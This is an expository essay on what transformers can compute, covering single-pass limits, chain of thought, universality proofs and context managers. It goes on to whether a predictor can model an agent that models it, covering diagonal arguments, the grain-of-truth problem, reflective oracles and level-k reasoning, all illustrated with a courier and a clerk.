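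These replies rest on the Church–Turing thesis, which nobody can prove because it equates a formal definition with an informal idea. If brains amplify random events, a program could match only the probabilities of what a person does, but that is enough for prediction. The objection would count against modelling only if some behaviour had probabilities that no program could approximate. Differences in how organisms and computers are built don't show that such behaviour exists.

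## Can transformers carry out universal computation?

A transformer carrying out a procedure given in its prompt passes the text through the same number of layers however many steps the procedure takes. What it can compute therefore depends on whether it has to answer at once or can write out intermediate steps first.

### The limits of a single pass

Complexity theorists compare a single pass through a transformer to a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from their inputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the length. These circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

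*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. The proofs build a small circuit for each part of each layer, then join these into one circuit, whose depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. This circuit needs majority gates to compute the averages that attention takes over the text. The proofs let the number of bits in each of the network's values grow slowly with the length of the input. If that number is fixed, as in real models, small circuits of fixed depth can imitate the network without majority gates. Such circuits can't determine, for lists of every length, whether a list contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

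TC0 circuits can track the courier with four states. Each empty visit moves her one step round the cycle of states, and finding a parcel leaves her state unchanged, so the order of the visits doesn't matter. A predictor that knows her starting state can count the empty visits in the log, divide by four and move her forward from that state by the remainder. Counting is in TC0.

Tracking a state becomes much harder when order matters. Suppose five lockers hold five different parcels, and every day a clerk swaps the contents of two lockers. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking arrangements of five objects is complete for NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, though nobody has proved it. With three or four objects, the problem is in TC0 because it can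 be broken down into simpler counting problems.

A network with enough layers can still track five parcels through a log of limited length. If it repeatedly combines the swaps in pairs, it needs about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. But for any fixed number of layers, this method fails once the log is long enough.

A single pass may also be unable to find the best plan. This problem is P-complete when every state is listed but actions have chance outcomes, as with a ferry that takes the courier across on only 70% of her attempts. If a single pass could solve such problems at every size, TC0 would contain every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled this out, but the usual belief is that P is much larger.

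### Writing the state into the text

Chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. The courier who adds one to a binary number by chalking lockers can illustrate this. She starts at the right-hand end and moves left, wiping off marks until she finds an unmarked locker, which she marks. We now add a rule that she then walks back to the right past unmarked lockers until she reaches the wall.

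Suppose lockers 1 and 2, counting from the right, have marks and locker 3 doesn't. A transformer that imitates her writes only the last column.

| Line | Where she is | What she finds | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locker 1 | A mark | Wipe, go left, keep adding |
| 2 | Locker 2 | A mark | Wipe, go left, keep adding |
| 3 | Locker 3 | No mark | Mark, go right, walk back |
| 4 | Locker 2 | No mark | Leave it, go right, walk back |

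To write line 4, the model has to work out where she is and what the locker contains, because the text states neither directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer can do this.

1. It adds up the movements so far. Two steps left and one step right put her one locker to the left of where she started, at locker 2.
2. It finds the most recent line written at that locker, which is line 2.
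3. It reads what she did there. She wiped off the mark, so the locker is now unmarked, although the original prompt lists it as marked.

Line 3 ends with "walk back", and the rule for walking back past an unmarked locker gives line 4. The text serves as the machine's tape. The model needs only a few layers to produce each line and reuses them for every line, so the number of successive steps can grow with the length of the text. The model can track the five parcels the same way, by writing out the new arrangement after every swap.

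### How far a longer chain extends a transformer's power

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain in expressive power depends closely on the length of the chain. The table combines its results with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Length of the chain | What some transformer can solve |
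|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ tokens | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ tokens | Everything a finite state machine can solve, but nothing that needs more than about $n^2$ steps |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

For a prompt of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, $\log n$ is about ten, so a few words of working add almost nothing. A chain of $r$ tokens is enough for about $r$ steps of a Turing machine. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises a result in the other direction, that a Turing machine can reproduce the chain in about $r^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 10,000, a transformer can therefore do the work of at least roughly 10,000 Turing machine steps and at most roughly 100 million.

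Even a long chain doesn't make the hardest planning problems practical. If the courier's town has gates that can be open or locked, deciding whether she can reach her goal is PSPACE-complete. Unless P equals PSPACE, the chain needed to decide this grows faster than any power of the problem's size.

### Universality with realistic attention

Many of these proofs use "hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position, so they have difficulty picking out the one line that shows what is in a locker. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a network that counts instead of searching.

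The network imitates a counter machine, which has a few counters instead of a tape. Each rule changes the counters by fixed amounts and can depend on whether a counter is at zero. Such machines are universal. For example, suppose the network has to accept a log if it contains an even number of empty visits. For a log with four empty visits, the counter starts at four, and the machine subtracts two until it reaches zero.

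The network writes a token that means "subtract two". To choose its next token, it counts four empty visits and one "subtract two" token, and calculates 4 − 2 × 1 = 2. Since this is more than zero, it writes the same token again. Now 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it writes the token for "accept". With five empty visits, the value would go from 1 to −1, no rule would apply, and the network would reject the log. The counter's value never appears in the text because the network can recalculate it from the counts.

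Counting ignores order, so this network can't, for example, recognise palindromes of every length. Jiang and colleagues add a relative position encoding, which adjusts the attention between two tokens according to where they are in the text, and prove that the result can simulate any Turing machine on any input. But the construction is extremely slow, because the network first writes filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, spells out the input. For an input of 50 symbols, this takes more than two quadrillion tokens. The proof shows that softmax attention doesn't prevent universality in principle, but it has little bearing on what a network can do with a realistic amount of text.

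### Universality in existing and untrained models

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, January 2026) reported that existing language models can carry out universal computation. The proof uses a Lag system, a set of rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the first two symbols determine which one or two symbols to add at the end, and the first symbol is then deleted. If the string is PQR and the rule for PQ is "add S", the next string is QRS.

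Researchers translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, all but 14 of which add a single symbol. They then searched automatically for a prompt that would make the language model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follow these rules, and found one that worked for all 1,857. They set the model to always give the same output for the same input, so checking the 1,857 rules is enough to cover computations of any length.

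Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. They trained an encoder and a decoder to translate the Lag system's symbols into vectors and back, but left the random network unchanged. For three network designs, each with 30 sets of random weights, they found translations that made the network follow every rule, provided that its vectors contained at least 64 numbers. They conclude that a language model has its computing power before training, and that training makes it easier to program because people can then give it instructions in ordinary language.

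In this proof, the network only has to turn two symbols into one or two others, which a lookup table with 1,857 rows could also do. A separate program stores the string, gives the network the first two symbols and deletes one of them. With the random networks, the trained encoder and decoder also contribute to the result, although only the random network combines the two symbols.

### One fixed model or a family of growing ones?

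Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of universality don't apply to the models people use. Universality requires one fixed system that can handle inputs of any length. A real model has a fixed context window (the most text it can process in one pass) and a fixed number of bits per value. Most proofs, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, assume that the model can attend to the whole input and everything it has written so far. Longer computations therefore need a larger window, and usually more bits per value.

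Cui and colleagues regard this as a family of growing models. They compare it to a family of circuits, with one circuit for inputs of length 10, another for length 11 and so on. Together the circuits may solve a problem at every length, but no single circuit is universal. Kolaitis and Sengupta instead treat input length as unlimited and not as part of the transformer's design, just as a finite automaton can read a string of any length. They call this a useful abstraction but note that real context windows are limited.

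Whichever convention we choose, what a real system does when the text outgrows its window depends on its context manager, the program that decides which text the model receives at each step. Some context managers replace old text with a summary when the window is full. Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed transformer with this kind of manager is no more powerful than a finite state machine.

To see why, suppose the model reads a long list of parcels and then has to check whether a second list is identical. Once it has read the first list, the only information it still has about that list is in the window. The number of possible windows is finite, so if the lists can be of any length, two different lists must leave the same window. If the second list matches one of them, the model will give the same answer whichever of the two it read first, and in one case that answer will be wrong. With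 100,000 kinds of token and a window of a million tokens, however, the number of possible windows is 1 followed by five million zeros.

Cui and colleagues also study a sliding window that starts at the front of the text. At each step, the model reads the front, the manager deletes the first token, and the new token goes to the end. The text never grows longer than the input, so memory is limited to an amount proportional to the input's length. A transformer with a two-token window can simulate any Turing machine that stays within this limit.

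| What the context manager does | Memory | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary when the window is full | Fixed | At most a finite state machine |
| Reads from the front, deletes one token and adds one | Proportional to the input | A Turing machine with that much memory |
| Reads from the front, deletes one token and adds one or two | Unlimited | Universal |
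| Lets the model read and write a separate memory | Unlimited | Universal |

Lewandowski and colleagues let the model add one or two tokens at each step, and Cui and colleagues agree that this can make a fixed system universal, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Universality depends on the 14 rules that add two symbols, because without them the string could never grow beyond its original length.

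They disagree about how much of the universality belongs to the language model. Calling it "intrinsic" to decoding is misleading if it suggests that an ordinary chat program has it. Such a program doesn't read from the front of the text and delete tokens as it goes. If it drops the oldest text when the window is full, each new token depends only on the current window, and there are finitely many possible windows, so the system can't be universal. Cui and colleagues seem right to emphasize the context manager, since the same model can be part of a finite state machine or a universal computer. They add that if the manager can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the transformer does.

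### Single transformers and systems with memory

In September, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single transformer with a fixed number of digits per value can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. Rounding makes its position encodings repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero.

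Exact values don't fully solve the problem. If a transformer has $L$ layers and the text has $n$ tokens, changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends only on the transformer. With two layers, the limit is 500 times smaller for a text of a million tokens than for one of a thousand. But changing a single digit in a long sum changes the correct answer. If the network has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it will therefore fail on sufficiently long sums. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with exact values could be universal without a condition of this kind.

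This result is compatible with the proof by Jiang and colleagues because the two concern different networks. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which lets one position keep most of the weight however long the text becomes. Qiao and colleagues don't scale the scores this way, so each position's share of the weight shrinks as the text grows.

Qiao and colleagues then show that a system is universal if it combines transformers of limited precision with a memory and a few simple tools. They call this system an agent, in the engineering sense of a program that calls a model repeatedly. In each cycle, one transformer selects the next step, another performs it, and a tool writes the result to the memory.

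They also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. In one condition, a language model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, but could write out its reasoning. In the other, the system chose and carried out one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operations, working one operation at a time raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. Across all the expressions, it reduced GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but increased its failures to finish or to follow the required format from 11 to 90.

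This experiment shows that a model can be unreliable long before it reaches its theoretical limits, and that external memory can help. It doesn't test the theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and an expression with 30 operations fits easily in these models' context windows.

### Learning to run programs

A proof of universality shows that suitable weights or a suitable prompt exists, but not that training would find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal say that they studied what transformers can express, not what transformers can learn.

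In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to run programs in MicroPy, a small universal programming language they designed. The model receives the program and its current state and predicts the next step. A procedure called PENCIL applies that step, and when part of a calculation is finished, it deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result. The text the model has to read therefore grows with the memory the program needs rather than with its running time.

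The training programs were random and took at most 128 lines to execute. The researchers then tested the model on human-written programs that copied or flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked or solved small logic puzzles. The longest run took 7,552 lines. The model predicted every token correctly in all 252 runs, which contained 224,708 lines in total.

Long calculations need accuracy this high. A model that made independent errors on 0.1% of lines would complete the longest run without a mistake only about once in 1,900 attempts.

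These results show that next-token training can teach a transformer a general procedure for running programs, but the tests were limited. The numbers had at most ten bits, the puzzles had at most four variables, and everything the model needed for a step had to fit in a window of 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues trained only one copy of the model. They designed the language so that a small set of local moves covers every program, and generated training examples to cover those moves. The model had to apply familiar moves many more times than in any training program, which is easier than discovering the moves from ordinary text.

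A network's design can also determine whether it learns a general method. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on five tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications, with chains of thought based on counter machines. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols. When the numbers were in binary, networks with the relative position encoding scored 100% on inputs of up to 300 symbols. Without it, they scored between 64% and 95% on inputs of the training length, and below 1% on longer ones.

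### What universality explains about modelling agents

If a network with random weights can be part of a universal computer, universality doesn't distinguish a good model of the courier from a network that contains no information about her. The random network could help run her program if someone supplied the program in the right code, but we couldn't use the network to find out which program she follows, what she wants or what she has seen. A predictor has to learn these things from data or find them in its prompt.

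The limits on a single pass matter more for forecasting her. Suppose she receives a list of 1,000 locker swaps each morning and goes to the depot named on the parcel that ends up in locker 1. A predictor might represent her rule but have too few layers to work out the answer in a single pass. If it can write down the arrangement after each swap, it can forecast her choice exactly. A wrong immediate answer is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has no model of her, so a tester should also let it write out its working.

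The context manager matters when a predictor simulates her over a long period. If the manager summarises the first week of a simulated month and leaves out an empty visit, the predictor can't use that visit in the third week unless it can look up the original text.

Training on a log of her visits does little to teach a predictor to write out intermediate steps, because the log contains her choices but not the calculations behind them, and training scores each token after a single pass. A predictor is more likely to learn to write these steps from texts that include them, such as worked examples, or from later training that rewards correct final answers.

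## Can a modeller model an agent that is modelling it?

A predictor that writes out its working can follow the courier's rule through 1,000 locker swaps. But her rule may include running the predictor herself. Suppose she owes a clerk some paperwork and wants to avoid him. Each morning he runs the predictor on her log and waits at the depot it predicts she will visit. She has copies of both the predictor and the log.

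### The courier who does the opposite

Every day she runs the predictor on the log so far and goes to the depot it didn't forecast. On the first day the log is empty. If the predictor forecasts A, she goes to B, and the log then contains one visit to B. If it next forecasts B, she goes to A. However the predictor uses the log, its forecast is wrong every day. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

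*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. The clerk could write a second program that runs the first and reverses its forecast, and it would predict the courier perfectly until she got a copy of it. So no single program can predict every such courier, although for each courier there is a program that can.

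The courier's rule is only a few instructions longer than the predictor. Legg uses this to show that a predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to a given length must itself be about that long. A short predictor can still succeed with some complicated agents. If the courier spends a month on intricate rounds and then always goes to A, a program that always forecasts A will be right from then on.

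The clerk's program can't avoid this problem by simulating the courier. The simulated courier would run the program, which would simulate her again, and so on, so the program would never produce a forecast.

### Probabilities, secret forecasts and deadlines

The clerk might use a predictor that gives probabilities. The courier then goes to the less likely depot, or to A if the two are equally likely. If the program gives A a probability of 0.7, she goes to B, and the program's loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The program can keep its loss down to about 0.69 by always giving each depot a probability of one half, but Legg shows that it can't do noticeably better than random guessing. When the program always gives one half, she goes to A every day. Anyone reading the log would spot this pattern, but the program can't use it, because raising the probability of A above one half would send her to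 B.

No forecast of this courier can be correct, because her behaviour jumps at one half. A correct forecast would exist if her probability of going to A changed continuously with the forecast. Suppose that when the forecast probability of A is $q$, she goes there with probability $0.9 - 0.6q$. A forecast of 0.5625 is then correct. In general, her probability of going to A can't be below $q$ at $q = 0$ or above it at $q = 1$, so if it changes continuously, it must equal $q$ at some point. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in 1954 that public forecasts can be correct in this way even though people react to them.

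Keeping the forecast secret helps only if she can't compute it herself, for example because it depends on the program's parameters or a note the clerk made about her. Then she can't reliably do the opposite of what he forecasts. She may still be hard to predict, though, because she can toss a coin or work out his forecasts from where he has been waiting.

A deadline can also protect the predictor. If the program takes an hour to run and the courier has to leave within ten minutes, she can't finish running it. A program that contains her rule could predict her choice by simulating her ten minutes of thinking, unless she has a quicker way to guess its forecast. But the predictor needs more time than she has. Legg points out that the diagonal argument still works when time and memory are limited, because reversing a forecast takes almost no computation. An agent with slightly more time than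 the predictor can therefore defeat it. Two agents with equal resources can't both rely on simulating each other in full.

### The grain of truth problem

The clerk and the courier are playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this game to a scene in *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. He reasons about what Westley expects him to think, and this reasoning has no natural end.

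Players who can't calculate each other's choices might still learn them from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. As *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) summarises the set-up, each player knows only their own payoffs, has probabilistic beliefs about the other's strategy, and updates those beliefs with Bayes' rule. Each then chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff over time, giving later payoffs less weight. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

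The proof requires the players' beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", which means in essence that each gives some positive probability to the policy the other follows. A small probability is enough. Suppose the clerk gives the courier's policy a probability of 1/1,000. According to a general bound in Sterkenburg (2026), *Solomonoff Induction*, his total loss then exceeds that of someone who knew her policy by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which over a year is less than 0.02 a day. If he gives her policy zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

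This condition is hard to meet because the courier's policy is a best response to her beliefs about the clerk. The clerk's beliefs therefore have to cover policies that depend on beliefs about players like him. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of policies for which the condition holds. For example, two couriers might decide each day whether to help each other load. Each saves effort by refusing, but both do better if both help, which makes this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under every policy in the class, a courier helps until some chosen day, or until the other refuses, and then refuses for good. A courier who is fairly sure the other will stop on day 50 does best to stop on day 49, which is also a policy in the class.

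If the class of policies also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's previous move, it no longer contains the best response. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that calculates the best response to every policy in a class usually has to be more powerful than those policies.

A player may also have reasons not to learn this way. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* shows by counterexample that in many kinds of game, players have no incentive to use a short-sighted form of such learning when their opponents use it. A courier who knows that the clerk learns from her log could visit A for a week to draw him there, then go to B on the day she most wants to avoid him.

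### Why Solomonoff's predictor is outside its own class

The obvious way to give the other player's policy some weight is to include every policy that a computer could follow. Solomonoff induction, the ideal of weighing up all programs and favouring short ones, does this for sequences. Its basic form is the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x),$$

where each $\mu_i$ is a computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences and $w_i$ is its starting weight. Rules that forecast well gain weight. If any computable process produces the data, including a random one, the mixture's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities.

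No program can compute these forecasts. If one could, the contrary courier could run it and always go to the depot to which it gave the lower probability. Her visits would then be a computable sequence, which the mixture is guaranteed to learn, but the program would never give the depot she visits next a probability above one half. Sterkenburg traces this argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. A clerk who used this mixture would be following a method outside the class he considers. If the courier used it too, the guarantee that each would learn to predict the other would no longer apply.

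The mathematician Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous with a wider class, which includes programs that may stop producing output. Their probabilities can add up to less than one, and a computer can approximate them from below. A mixture of them all does belong to the class. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that these ratios are harder to compute. They are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but can't show how close it has come.

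Anyone using such a predictor would eventually have to stop refining the guess and act. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which some courier can defeat. Sterkenburg adds that allowing more powerful hypothetical machines doesn't help, because the same argument applies to them.

### An oracle that can toss a coin

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a certain output, even if that program uses the same oracle. When asked whether the probability that the courier will go to A is above one half, the oracle must answer "yes" if it is above and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly one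 half, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose the courier asks this question about herself and does the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", she would always go to B and the answer would be false. If it always answered "no", she would always go to A, and that answer would be false too. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer "yes" half the time. She then goes to A with probability exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. The forecast is correct, but it doesn't help the clerk predict where she will go.

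Leike and colleagues give every player access to the same reflective oracle. The resulting class of policies contains all computable policies, along with the best responses for players who are uncertain which policy in the class they face. A player finds a best response by asking the oracle which of two actions is worth more. If they are worth the same, the oracle answers at random and the player follows its answer, so players can randomise without being programmed to.

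Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their method searches through finite tables of answers, where the table at step $k$ covers the first $k$ questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $1/2^k$. The search runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps, rejects any table that contradicts the results, and backtracks if it can't extend the current one. The tables eventually settle into a consistent oracle, but someone running the search can't tell how long that will take.

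Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, because it concentrated on players who don't know the game. They fill this gap by constructing a policy that gives weight to every policy in the class and is itself in the class. Players who start with these beliefs in a repeated game they know come close to a Nash equilibrium. If the clerk and the courier care almost entirely about today's result, both end up choosing each depot about half the time.

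Learning can still fail if the players don't know the game. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, a clerk repeats A, A, B and a courier always goes to A. They meet on two days out of three, and she could easily do better. But if each starts out nearly certain that any change of routine would bring permanent disaster, neither will experiment. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by having a player pick a hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. Some limit-computable strategies of this kind approach equilibrium in every computable game.

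Earlier proofs seemed to rule out this solution. John Nachbar had shown that no class of policies can meet a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions. The oracle's class violates the condition that each random policy must have a deterministic counterpart in the class. One policy in the class uses the oracle to act against the first program on a list of all programs on day one, the second on day two, and so on, so no deterministic program can always choose actions that this policy might take.

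Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that after small random changes to the payoffs in matching pennies, the two actions are almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this because their class excludes arbitrary changes to the payoffs and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties between the actions. These ties seem a fragile basis for predicting real people. The players must also share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might make sense for members of a common culture.

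### Predicting oneself together with everyone else

The courier reacts to what she expects the clerk to do, so a clerk who wants to predict her must also predict himself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal agent based on this idea. The agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that contain the agent itself, and it forecasts both its own actions and everything it will observe.

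Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 4. An agent that considers its copy's choice independent, with a probability $r$ of helping, expects $3r$ from helping and $3r + 1$ from refusing, so it refuses. An embedded agent may instead believe that its copy will make the same choice with probability $c$. It then expects

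$$3c \ \text{ from helping and } \ c + 4(1-c) = 4 - 3c \ \text{ from refusing},$$

so it helps whenever $c$ is above 2/3.

Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning, which follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends refusing, because helping doesn't cause the copy to help. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Either way, the agent has to judge the similarity correctly. The driverless van that replaced the courier went wrong because it treated its own random choice as evidence. An embedded agent that overestimates how much a stranger resembles it could likewise help and get nothing in return.

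Meulemans and colleagues give these agents a grain of truth by combining reflective oracles with starting beliefs that favour universes with short descriptions. These beliefs also favour universes in which agents resemble each other, because it takes less to describe one program that runs twice than two unrelated programs. The agents converge to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This can differ from a Nash equilibrium, as it does for the two copies. No computer could run the ideal agents exactly, because they rely on an oracle that no program can fully compute.

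### Stopping after a few levels

A practical system can stop the regress at a fixed depth. Albrecht and Stone cite computer models of "I believe that you believe" reasoning from as early as 1986. In the version that economists call level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1.

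Suppose the clerk's habit is to wait at A on 60% of days and the courier's is to go there on 70%.

| Level | Clerk, who wants to meet her | Courier, who wants to avoid him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to A on 60% of days | Goes to A on 70% of days |
| 1 | Expects her mostly at A, so goes to A | Expects him mostly at A, so goes to B |
| 2 | Expects her at B, so goes to B | Expects him at A, so goes to B |

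A level-2 courier always avoids a level-1 clerk, but a level-2 clerk meets her every day. The clerk's forecast therefore depends on getting her level right, which he can try to learn. If he gives a 60% chance to level 0 and 40% to level 2, the probability that she goes to A is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so he waits at B. If she turns up at B, the probability that she is at level 2 rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.18), or about 0.69.

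People seem to stop reasoning about each other after a few steps. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, players chose numbers from 0 to 100 and tried to come closest to two thirds of the average. Each step of reasoning about the other players multiplies the guess by two thirds, so repeating it endlessly leads to 0. Many first choices were near 33 or 22, which are one and two steps from a starting guess of 50.

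Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, extend nested modelling to situations that change over time. A POMDP is a planning problem in which the state is partly hidden. In the interactive version, the hidden state includes the other agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent, and so on until the nesting stops at a fixed depth. After each day, the clerk must consider what the courier may have seen and how it would have changed her beliefs about him.

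The number of models can grow quickly with depth. If the clerk considers ten possible models of the courier, and each of these contains ten models of him, he has 100 models at the second level and 10,000 at the fourth. In a group of four people, where everyone considers ten models of each of the other three, the fourth level has $30^4$, or 810,000. Each model may also involve a hard planning problem. The table above avoids this growth because it has only one model of each player per level.

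Nested models also don't meet the grain of truth condition, which requires a modeller to give some probability to the other agent's actual way of reasoning. A level-2 player assumes that the other player is at a lower level, so two level-2 players each wrongly expect to reason at a higher level than the other. This matters less for predicting people who do stop after a step or two than for predicting a copy of the modeller.

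### Learning about partners from play

A modeller can avoid explicit nesting by learning directly from how others behave. The simplest way is fictitious play, where the clerk counts the courier's visits to each depot. This takes almost no computation, but the courier can keep the same counts, use them to predict where the clerk will go, and choose a different depot. Albrecht and Stone explain that early methods assumed the modelled agent's behaviour was fixed because an agent that adapts is harder to track.

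Neural networks can learn to identify different kinds of partner. A network trained to play with many partners could summarise each one's past behaviour, as ToMnet does, and use the summary to choose its own moves. Most of the computation would then happen during training, so the network wouldn't have to work through nested beliefs before every move.

But the partner may be learning too, so data from past games can describe behaviour it has since changed. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method that accounts for how an agent's actions will affect its partner's next round of learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained this way mostly learned to cooperate by reciprocating each other's moves, whereas ordinary learners ended up not cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues object that methods like this often implicitly assume that the partner isn't using the same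 kind of method, so the modeller again treats the other agent as less sophisticated than itself.

Learned inference takes little compute to use, but it lacks the guarantee that Kalai and Lehrer proved. A network may do well with every type of partner it trained with and still fail against a copy of itself, or against a courier who runs the network and does the opposite of what it predicts.
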